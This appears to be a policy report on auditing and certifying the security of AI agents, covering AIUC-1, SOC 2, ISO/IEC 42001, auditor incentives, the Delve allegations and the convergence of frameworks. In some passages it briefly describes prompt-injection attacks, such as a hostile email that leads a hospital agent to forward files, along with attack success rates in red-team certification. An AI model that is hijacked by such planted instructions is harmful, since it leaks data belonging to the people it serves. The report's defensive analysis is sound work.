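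The theorem proves that no checker can verify every truth about the prompts a policy blocks. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. The unprovable statements concern the length of the programs that could write a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and they apply to prompts the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses every message is a counterexample to his conclusion, because it is also a finite set of rules and no prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, so a proof of the broader claim would need to assume that the system answers legitimate requests.

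A second theorem extends the result to models that limit prompt length, as all real ones do. The number of blocked prompts is then finite. Once *n* is large enough for short programs to output all of them, the statement is false, and the checker correctly does not verify it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, which makes the extension weaker than the original.

Neither theorem deals with change over time or with how hard it is to find a successful attack. CAISI's tests are better evidence that a certificate becomes less reliable over time, and they support the same advice. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. An auditor can't certify that an agent resists every prompt, but can report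 how much effort a skilled team put into attacking it, and when.

### The case for certifying management

A certificate that covers no attacks can still be useful evidence in a security audit, because NIST recommends ongoing practices and a company's management determines whether they continue. A test of Alder's agent in March can't show whether anyone will look for new attacks in April. An auditor of the management system can check last year's records to see whether staff tested the agent after each change, who read the results and how long the repairs took.

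A management certificate can also cover products that don't exist yet. The hospital may use a supplier for ten years, and in that time the supplier may replace every model it sells. Outside testing of every version of each agent would be expensive, and small suppliers might not manage it.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification also has the advantage of outside oversight. An accreditation body can question how a certifier audits against the standard, whereas AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, as Zeltser points out. He expects the value of an AIUC-1 certificate to become clear only after several audit cycles.

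A company can still keep thorough records of an agent that is easy to hijack, so for a single purchase of a high-risk agent, a recent technical test should count for more than a management certificate. To show that management certificates also prevent attacks, someone would have to count successful attacks on certified and uncertified companies with similar products. Until then, a certificate is useful to the hospital mainly because a certified supplier ought to have written risk assessments, test results and records of repairs. The hospital can ask Alder for all three, and if Alder can't produce them, the hospital has good reason to doubt the audit as well.

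## What do commercial auditors gain from leniency, and what would change that?

If Alder can't produce its records, its auditor may have been careless, but the auditor also had reasons not to check closely, because Alder chose and paid it. This client-pays model is normal for ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1.

### What a lenient report is worth

A company often buys an audit because a customer has asked for one, so it may want a clean report more than an accurate one. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business, so an auditor who delivers bad news risks losing next year's fee. An auditor can be lenient without lying, for example by accepting a screenshot instead of running a test, calling a weakness minor, or letting the company leave its riskiest agent out of scope.

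Clients also want speed, because they may need the report to close a sale. Dozens of companies now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2 audits, and some promise results within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). KPMG, a large audit firm, expects the software to make SOC 2 more affordable for small businesses. But an auditor with a few days to finish may take the client's word on matters that need a closer look. The auditors who complain about this in the Journal also have an interest in the argument, because they are losing business to cheaper rivals.

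The software companies also refer clients to auditors, and these referrals can be worth more than any single client's fee. An auditor that gets most of its work from one software company could lose hundreds of future clients by writing a strict report. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that accountants should be wary of. Some software companies sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee. Others impose a deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or require the auditor to pay for access to the evidence. The profession's code requires the auditor to set the fee, and promising a "clean audit" in advertising may break the rules.

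An auditor that also sells fixes for the problems it finds may end up checking its own work. AIUC-1 carries a version of this risk, because if an agent failed AIUC's test after AIUC's team had helped fix the agent's gaps, AIUC would partly be reporting on its own advice.

Few of these incentives would matter if buyers read the reports closely. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes purchasing teams that demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. Chio runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers and gives no figures, but the behaviour makes sense because a buyer who needs the product has little to gain from finding a reason to reject it.

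A simple inequality shows how these pressures combine for an auditor who cares only about money. Skipping some of the work saves the auditor *c*. A strict report raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. A lenient report comes to light with probability *p*, which costs the auditor *L*. Leniency then pays if

*c* + *qV* > *pL*

Suppose, using invented figures, that leniency saves the auditor $3,000 of work, and that a strict report adds a 50% chance of losing a client worth $20,000. Leniency is then worth $13,000 to the auditor. To deter it, exposure must cost the auditor more than $1.3 million if 1% of lenient reports come to light, or more than $65,000 if 20% do.

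Most auditors presumably also care about doing honest work, so the inequality doesn't predict what any of them will do. It is still useful for judging remedies, because a remedy has to change at least one of these quantities.

### Firms that gain from bad news

Companies that sell defences have the opposite incentive. Cisco publishes tests in which attackers often succeed, and it also sells AI Defense, which is supposed to stop them. Such a company can make the results alarming without inventing anything, by choosing prompts that are known to work, allowing many attempts, and rating borderline findings as severe.

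A firm that sells both testing and repairs can gain from being strict in the first test and lenient in the second. Finding many problems at first helps to sell the repairs, and finding few afterward suggests that the repairs worked. The client can reduce this risk by hiring another firm for the second test, or at least by insisting on attacks that the repair team hasn't seen.

A hospital can't get the truth by averaging a lenient audit from a supplier and an alarming test from a security vendor, because the two biases don't cancel out. But an alarming result is easier to check. If the vendor supplies the hostile email and the log of the agent forwarding the files, the weakness is real whoever profits from the finding, though the hospital should still be sceptical about the severity rating. The hospital can't check a clean result this way, so it has to trust the auditor much more.

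### The Delve affair

The most detailed recent accusations of sham auditing come from ordinary security compliance, not from audits of AI systems. They concern Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies pass SOC 2, ISO 27001 (a standard for managing information security) and other schemes. Its two founders left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to the university's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

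*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at a client company who exchanged information with people at other clients. The article draws on their experience and on audit reports from a spreadsheet that was open to the public.

By this account, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. Even if everything else was free, that leaves only $30 an hour for the testing. DeepDelver also alleges that the client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work, and that the page mentioned a penetration test that never took place.

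Delve denies the allegations. The table lists the main ones alongside the replies reported in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

| Allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical apart from the client's name and logo | Delve doesn't issue reports |
| Draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had submitted evidence | Independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions |
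| Delve supplied fake evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened | The materials were standard templates |

Similar wording alone proves little, because auditors often reuse standard text, which could explain why hundreds of companies described their controls in the same words. However, Chio reports that the alleged similarities include grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions, and that the drafts also contained test procedures written in advance. Reusing templates would not explain why auditors reached their conclusions before seeing any evidence. An auditor could still have replaced the draft conclusions after doing the tests, so an investigator would have to compare the signed reports with the auditors' working papers.

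Delve is right that the auditor is responsible for the opinion in a SOC 2 report. If the allegations are true, this means the auditors share the blame, but it doesn't make the reports any better. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms. The accountants' ethics guidance warns about this kind of dependence on referrals.

The allegations have had consequences, whether or not they are true. The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company. The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised to act against any of its members who had broken professional standards, avoided peer review or worked without a licence.

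Delve was also sued over a data breach. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used software library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, describes five class actions that followed. In one, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, the plaintiffs also sued Delve and the company behind LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas. Their amended complaint of 5 April alleges that LiteLLM got its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve and that Mercor relied on them.

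The plaintiffs allege at least 494 fabricated reports, which goes further than DeepDelver's claim that 493 of 494 were nearly identical. They also argue that LiteLLM implicitly admitted the certifications were inadequate by leaving Delve after the breach. This argument is weak, because a company might well drop a supplier under suspicion whether or not the supplier was guilty. Even if the reports were fabricated, an honest auditor might also have passed LiteLLM, since attackers can steal a password from a company with reasonable controls. When ComplianceHub described the case, no court had found any of the defendants liable.

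### How a lenient auditor gets caught

The allegation of near-identical reports depended on a leak. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a buyer normally sees one report from each supplier and has nothing to compare it with. A month before DeepDelver's article, Terry O'Brien of Schellman complained in the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

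Reputation is therefore a weak deterrent. A lenient auditor's reputation suffers only after someone notices the leniency, and much of the damage may fall on others. IANS Research warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may face the legal consequences themselves. Honest auditors also suffer when buyers lose faith in SOC 2 reports generally.

Accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits must undergo peer review, in which an outside accountant checks a sample of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA warned its reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often too few, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If there are warning signs, such as unreasonable deadlines, the reviewer may select about five audits by different partners and compare the reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures would mean that the firm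 had not followed professional standards, even if nobody proved fraud.

If a fifth of a firm's audits are lenient, a reviewer who picks one at random has a 20% chance of choosing a lenient one. Picking five raises the chance of including at least one to about 67%. The reviewer still has to recognise the leniency, but a set of near-identical reports should be easy to notice.

The AICPA's scheme has its own weak points. Lema notes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new audit firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. A firm also usually chooses and pays its own reviewer, just as clients choose and pay their auditors. Buyers can at least check whether a review exists. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer review records and matched them to 261 firms that audit for SOC 2. Lema sells products in this market, as does Rubbinaccio's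 employer, Secureframe.

Accreditation bodies also provide outside oversight of ISO certifiers, but a client can still choose the accredited certifier with a reputation for being the most lenient. AIUC-1's auditors answer to AIUC, which wants more companies to buy the certification.

### Assigning auditors at random

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

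The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. The treatment group had four new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

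Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors invented readings so that plants would pass.

Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully in the treatment group, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

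The researchers introduced most of the rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors might not be enough on its own. It reduces *q* in the inequality to zero, because an assigned auditor can't lose the client by being strict, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by skipping the work. Repeating some of the measurements raises *p*, which makes skipping work riskier.

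Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI security auditors, so we don't know how lenient they are or how much assignment would help. The method should transfer most easily to controls that clearly pass or fail. For example, a second auditor could log in with an agent's credentials, try to change the logs, and compare the result with the first auditor's report.

Attack tests are harder to check because honest results vary. Suppose two auditors run the same attacks on the same frozen system, and the first reports 2 successes in 100 attempts while the second reports 12. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so someone should ask the first auditor to explain the result. A gap between 5 and 12 successes could plausibly be due to chance.

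Looking for similar bunching below the limit would be a cheaper check. If a certifier set a maximum attack success rate of 5% and published every result without company names, a cluster just under 5% would be a warning sign. The cluster would justify repeating some tests, but it wouldn't prove misconduct, because vendors might also have repaired their agents until they just passed.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's factories couldn't avoid an audit, whereas an AI supplier that doesn't want an assigned auditor can choose another certificate or none. AIUC could still assign auditors for AIUC-1, since it already decides which firms may perform the audits. It would risk losing some suppliers to easier schemes, unless buyers insisted on AIUC-1. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the worst polluters. Outside regulated uses, it would mostly be up to buyers to act on a bad AI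 audit.

### Licensing private verifiers

Governments could license private auditors and withdraw the licences of those that are too lenient. In legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version, which she calls "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to account. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the main reasons for such schemes, which are that private verifiers are closer to the technology than legislators and that competition should push them to keep their methods current.

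Several governments have taken up the idea, mostly for AI safety in general. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, but it failed this session. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version, in which developers who take part gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

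LawAI, a research institute, objects that developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. A licensed verifier would have the same reason to please its clients as an unlicensed one. Supporters often point to other industries, such as financial auditing, where public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. A commentary in Fortune (2026), for example, correctly argues that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but this doesn't answer LawAI's objection.

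SOC 2 is a useful test of licensing because only licensed accountants may sign the reports. Licensing hasn't removed the pressure for speed and low fees, and the AICPA now has to tell peer reviewers how to spot identical reports. Hadfield's proposal could do better if the government regularly repeated some of the verifiers' tests and withdrew licences when the results were bad. Withdrawing a licence would be difficult in a scheme as small as Connecticut's, where each verifier might account for a fifth of the market, but developers looking for a lenient verifier would have only five firms to choose from.

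Legal protection makes the problem worse. If a certificate helps a developer defend itself in court, a pass is worth more and the developer will look harder for a verifier that grants one. Lawsuits can also expose bad audits, so discouraging them lowers *p*. Connecticut's version is safer in this respect than a full shield, because certification helps the developer in court but does not fully protect it from liability.

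### Making the verifier pay for mistakes

LawAI would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would presumably still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. A verifier that loses money when it is wrong has a reason to be careful, even if the client pays it.

AIUC makes a similar argument about itself. It writes AIUC-1, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors, and sells insurance to certified companies. Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. For example, an easier standard would attract more applicants, and the company behind each certified agent is a potential insurance customer. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings and which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by rating investments too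 highly.

AIUC's founders reply that the company would directly bear losses on certified agents. If so, the comparison with the rating agencies is unfair, since the agencies didn't have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond failed. But accounts differ on who pays the claims. According to one, a partner insurer provides the policies and AIUC earns a commission.

Suppose a vendor pays $50,000 a year for a policy, and a hijacked agent causes a claim of $1 million. An insurer that carries the whole risk pays out the equivalent of 20 years of premiums. A company that sold the policy for a 15% commission has earned $7,500 and may owe nothing. It would still have some reason to be careful, because the insurer might end the agreement or cut its commission after heavy losses, but the incentive would be much weaker than the founders claim.

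The hospital can ask Birch which insurer its policy names, though the policy may not show whether AIUC shares the losses through a separate contract. AIUC could settle the question by publishing what share of each claim it bears. The hospital should also check that Birch has bought a policy at all, because AIUC can't lose money on claims against a certified agent that isn't insured.

Tests may not become stricter even when an insurer bears the losses, because it can also protect itself by charging more, capping its payments or excluding certain attacks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that this happened with insurance against cyberattacks. That market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without learning to verify whether their clients were controlling it.

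CSIS, a US think tank, traces the problem to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the controls clients claim to have actually exist. They also can't tell whether a client has become careless after buying insurance (moral hazard), or whether the riskiest companies are the keenest to buy it (adverse selection). The arrangement that gives AIUC conflicts of interest also gives it information that most insurers lack, because AIUC attacks each agent every quarter.

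AIUC could test agents while another body sets the standard and issues certificates, which would keep the information and reduce the conflict of interest. The insurer could then refuse to cover an agent that it thought the certifier had passed too easily. Publishing figures on claims would also help. If agents with worse test results led to more claims, that would be good evidence that the tests measured something useful. Because the product is new and there are few claims, it may take years to find out.

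Insurance also discourages leniency only when someone notices the harm and can trace it. If Birch's agent leaked patients' addresses and nobody ever connected the leak to the agent, neither Birch nor its insurer would pay, and a lenient test would have cost AIUC nothing.

### Would nonprofit auditors be stricter?

A nonprofit auditor has no shareholders, but if its income comes from the companies it audits, it can lose clients just as a commercial firm can. Donations avoid that problem but may create others. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit institute, AVERI, to promote independent audits of leading AI developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that its funders include AIUC, which would benefit if more buyers demanded audits. The institute has also received donations from current and former employees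 of AI developers, though not from executives. These donations don't show that its work is biased, and readers can take them into account because the funders are public.

Brundage and colleagues propose a mixture of for-profit and nonprofit auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. Even a nonprofit that refuses the developer's money needs its permission to inspect an unreleased model, so a developer could reward lenient auditors with access and keep out strict ones. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to give access to any auditor a regulator assigns.

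Without such a law, the pressure has to come from people who can refuse to do business. Brundage told Fortune that large companies buying AI models might demand audits, as could insurers and investors. SOC 2 spread largely because customers demanded it, and many suppliers responded by looking for the quickest and cheapest report. Buyers would gain more from demanding audits if they also controlled the choice of auditor. A group of hospitals could publish a list of auditors it trusts, draw one at random for each product, and require the supplier to pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The group could spend part of the fund on repeating some of the tests. A supplier could easily refuse these terms from one small hospital, but less easily from a national health service.

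## Are the frameworks and the audit market converging?

A group of hospitals could set common terms more easily if the available audits were already similar. The frameworks' vocabularies, their requirements, the audit firms and the strictness of the audits could each be converging. The firms are converging fastest. The vocabularies are also increasingly linked, but the requirements have converged much less. Strictness matters most to a buyer, but nobody seems to have measured it.

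### Vocabulary

Frameworks increasingly refer to each other. OWASP expanded the mappings in its 2026 LLM list, which now cover NIST, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. A mapping doesn't require either framework to change its definitions, so the number of mappings can grow without the definitions becoming more alike.

A newer group called MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) wants common definitions as well. OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the security training organisation SANS Institute and two others formed it on 21 April 2026, according to SANS's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The members plan to share their roadmaps and agree on the meaning of "safety", "security" and "risk". The work seems to be at an early stage, since they still have to define "security".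 OWASP's AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the members' standards.

SANS Institute argues that fragmented guidance leads to security incidents. Its evidence is a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. But a team can lack skills even if every framework agrees, so the survey doesn't show that fragmented guidance causes breaches.

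Formal standards could spread a common vocabulary further. The OWASP AI Exchange says on its home page that it shaped both the draft security standard for the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems. The claim about the EU draft is plausible because Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, also co-edits that standard. The size of the contribution is harder to establish, because a published ISO standard names the committee responsible for it but not the people whose text the committee used.

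ISO/IEC 27090 entered its final approval ballot in March 2026, according to an unsigned wiki page, *ISO/IEC 42001*. The same page describes it as guidance that organisations can't be certified against. It could therefore give auditors shared terms, but not a shared threshold for passing an audit. The EU standard could have more effect, because providers will have a legal reason to follow it once the Commission cites it.

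### Requirements

Two frameworks can refer to each other often and still require different things. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* examined NIST's table linking its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Of the table's 281 links, 79 go to the standard's mandatory clauses and 202 to Annex B, which contains implementation guidance. None go to Annex A, the list of controls that certification auditors examine. The table also uses a draft of the standard instead of the published edition.

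The gap is smaller than the title suggests. The guidance in Annex B follows the order of the controls in Annex A, so a reader can usually find the matching control. But an organisation can satisfy a control without following its guidance, which means that almost three-quarters of the links lead to advice that a certified company may not have followed.

Some schemes have begun to display each other's results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that, since June 2026, a company listed in the STAR register can add an AIUC-1 mark to its entry if it holds that certificate. STAR already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The shared listing saves the hospital some searching but doesn't change the requirements behind each mark. Birch's entry could carry the AIUC-1 mark for its appointment agent, and a hurried buyer might wrongly assume that the mark also covers Birch's uncertified letter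 agent.

### What the AICPA and AIUC agreed

Under a partnership announced on 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC are developing a joint assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reports. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched. However, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

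A joint certification doesn't mean that the two sets of requirements have merged. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria in a separate consultation. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it opened in October, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) gives the deadline for comments as 15 January 2027. KPMG expects the revision to streamline the criteria and cover newer technologies such as AI. Streamlining could make SOC 2 reports easier to compare, or it could remove requirements that some suppliers find inconvenient. The effect will depend more on the final wording than on the number of criteria.

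The partnership's effect depends on who signs each document. If an accountant signs one opinion that also covers the agent's controls, the profession's rules on independence and peer review should apply to the AI part too. If the supplier instead receives a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate in one package, each may have its own scope, dates and responsible organisation. A hospital that is offered a pilot report should ask which of these it has, and who is responsible for the attack tests.

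### The same firms, selling more certificates

The clearest convergence is among auditors. Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. Sensiba later joined as the sixth, and named the other five as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Most of these firms were selling security audits long before AIUC existed.

Sensiba's other services include SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and penetration testing. The accounting firm Aprio has expanded similarly. It already certified companies to ISO 27001 and gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). Suppliers can increasingly buy several certificates from one firm.

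This should make audits somewhat more alike, because the same staff will bring the same habits to each scheme, but six firms may still reach different verdicts on the same agent. Sensiba first received provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which the accrediting body observes the auditor at work. The accrediting body can detect incompetence by watching one audit, but it can't tell from that whether Sensiba is stricter than BDO.

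Audit firms are also becoming customers for certification. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its aIQ Capture tool was the first at a Big Four accounting firm to gain AIUC-1 certification. The tool interviews KPMG's staff by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risks.

The tool went through more than 900 technical tests. Sensiba says that agents face thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. Both figures can be true because one test may contain several prompts, but KPMG's total also includes tests for hallucinations and content safety. A buyer comparing two AIUC-1 certificates should therefore ask for the number of prompt injection attempts rather than the number of tests.

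### How many initiatives are there?

The Cloud Security Alliance has cited a count of 18 AI security initiatives, which is often taken as a sign of fragmentation. The count comes from the security vendor Zenity (2026), where Taylor Roberts listed each initiative's goals, backers and output. He labelled each one as shipped, early stage, opaque or dormant, and sorted them by purpose.

| Main purpose | Initiatives |
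|---|---|
| Defending infrastructure | 3 |
| Standards and good practice for securing AI | 6 |
| Government and international coordination | 4 |
| Open-source tools | 3 |
| Sharing information and red teaming | 2 |

This is one author's selection, and its boundaries are debatable. Roberts left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open models, because it aims to prevent a few companies from controlling AI rather than to improve security. Only six of the 18 mainly write standards or good practice, and only two or three work on certification, so the list shouldn't be read as 18 competing audit frameworks.

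The initiatives do overlap in one area, agent security, which seven of them address. Roberts warns that these seven may settle on incompatible standards before anyone reconciles them. He says no shared working group connects six of them: CoSAI, OWASP, MLCommons, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST's Agent Standards Initiative and the Open Secure AI Alliance. But four of the organisations behind these six founded MOSAIC in April to provide the coordination he says is missing, though it may not have achieved much by the time he wrote four months later.

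The seventh is China's standards programme, in which Chinese companies and research institutes write the rules. Zenity sees no meaningful channel between it and the other government efforts. But China's national standards body takes part in ISO's committees on AI and security, so the approaches could converge through an international standard. A company that sells in both China and Europe would still need different evidence for China's numerical tests and Europe's broad legal duties.

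### The newcomers of 2026

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Eight days later, the alliance introduced its SAFE guidelines and open tools for securing agents at the Black Hat security conference (Kerravala, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*). The alliance promotes defences that users can inspect. Zenity counts more than 100 companies as participants, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not members. The guidelines may give sensible advice, but they also give suppliers another document to map.

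The Agent Control Standard is a less clear case of divergence, because its creators donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation in September. OWASP's risk lists describe what can go wrong, whereas the new standard covers enforcing limits while an agent is running. For the hospital's mail agent, a risk list might include unnecessary permissions, while runtime enforcement would block a forbidden message before it was sent. The donation adds another document, but OWASP already publishes the agentic list, so it can keep the terms of the two consistent more easily than a rival organisation could.

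Different components are also getting separate lists. OWASP has one for language model applications and another for agents, and Cisco has one for connections between agents and tools. A supplier whose product includes all three must work out which list covers each weakness. The split helps developers who maintain only one component, and it would do little harm if each list stated where its coverage ends and the next list's begins.

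### Who gains from one standard?

Buyers would like one report that answers all their questions. Suppliers and auditors can gain almost as much from reusing evidence across several reports. Suppose five customers each demand a different certificate. Each audit takes 300 hours, including 200 spent on evidence that all five schemes need, such as records of staff access and approved changes. Five separate audits would take 1,500 hours. Collecting the shared evidence once would reduce that to 700 (200 + 5 × 100).

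Sensiba uses this argument to sell ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 together. The saving is worthwhile, but certificates that rest on the same evidence are less independent, so the hospital shouldn't count five of them as five confirmations. If five auditors working separately each had a 20% chance of overlooking a fault in the access records, all five would overlook it only about 0.03% of the time. If one auditor checked the records for all five certificates, the chance of overlooking it would be 20%.

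Companies that sponsor standards have other reasons to take part. When Zenity took a seat on CoSAI's governing board, it told customers that working groups were already writing the standards they would adopt in the next 18 months. A vendor in those groups learns early what customers will ask for and can argue for requirements its product already meets. These advantages give each vendor a reason to want influence over a successful standard. That influence isn't necessarily bad for security, since vendors see many attacks.

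A company benefits even more from owning the standard. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to build insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). That business would grow if AIUC-1 became the usual requirement. NVIDIA differs in that it gives away the alliance's guidelines, but it too started its own group while remaining a sponsor of CoSAI.

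Mappings spread faster than mergers partly because a mapping makes a framework more useful to people who already use another one, without its owner giving up anything. In a merger, at least one owner loses control of the text and perhaps the income that comes with it.

### Competition and strictness

Competition between schemes makes them less strict when buyers treat all certificates as equal. Suppose a lenient certificate costs a supplier $20,000 and a strict one costs $80,000, including repairs to the product. If customers accept either, the supplier has no commercial reason to spend the extra $60,000, and the strict scheme will lose business or relax its rules.

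A few demanding customers are enough to change this. If the supplier has 50 potential customers, each worth $10,000 in profit, the strict certificate pays for itself once seven of them refuse to buy without it. The other 43 would benefit too, even if they never read a report. However, the seven must be able to tell which scheme is strict, and the certificates rarely show this.

Competition can also make schemes more demanding by exposing what rival schemes don't test. Sensiba sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but when promoting AIUC-1, it points out that the ISO standard doesn't measure whether an agent's safeguards work. Customers who hear this may start asking ISO-certified companies for attack tests. The AICPA's plan to modernise SOC 2 may respond to the same pressure, although complaints about rushed and copied reports also gave it reason to act.

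Agreement on one weak standard would remove this pressure. If every certifier adopted the requirement in EN 304 223 that systems withstand attacks, but none set a maximum attack success rate, their vocabulary and requirements would match. An easily hijacked agent could still receive the same certificate as a well-defended one. The hospital would be worse off than now if the common certificate replaced one that included a demanding test.

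To measure strictness, researchers could build 100 agents with serious, known weaknesses and another 100 without them, and submit both sets to each scheme without revealing which is which. The share of weak agents that fail would show how strict a scheme is, and the share of sound agents that pass would show whether it simply fails every agent. If one scheme rejected 80 of the weak agents this year and another rejected 40, and both rejected 45 next year, the schemes would have converged, but buyers would on average be less well protected.

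### PCI DSS: one standard with an enforcer

Credit card companies once had the same problem. Visa, Mastercard and others each ran a security programme for shops and payment processors, so a business that took several cards could face several sets of rules. In December 2004, the card companies aligned their programmes in the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In 2006, five of them founded a council to maintain the standard and approve assessors.

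The merger of requirements succeeded and has lasted for two decades. The card companies could insist on it because a shop that can't take cards loses customers, and they can fine the banks that handle a shop's payments. No organization has comparable power over AI security yet. A large health service or a cloud provider might be able to impose requirements on its own suppliers, but not on the whole market.

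Even under a common standard, PCI DSS, a company could satisfy an assessor and still be open to a very large attack. Assessors found the payment processor Heartland compliant in April 2008, the year attackers stole data on about 130 million cards from it. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing 40 million card numbers. These cases don't show that PCI DSS was useless, because nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

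Many companies also fell out of compliance between assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, reported that about 28% of organisations fully met the standard at interim checks in 2019, down from about 55% in 2016. Most of the standard's requirements cover fairly stable things such as passwords, networks and stored data. A common certificate for AI agents, which change much faster, would probably need more frequent checks.

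### Common Criteria: recognising each other's certificates

By the early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries had developed their own criteria for evaluating security products, and a vendor might need a separate evaluation for each market. The governments combined these in the Common Criteria, first published in 1996. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US agreed to recognise each other's certificates, and many more countries joined later.

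The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly a laboratory checked a product against its stated security claims. Countries generally recognised certificates up to the fourth level. But a high level is weak evidence of security if the claims are modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002 against requirements written for settings where users were well managed and had no hostile intent. Those requirements may have suited an office with trustworthy staff, but a computer on the internet was exposed to hostile outsiders.

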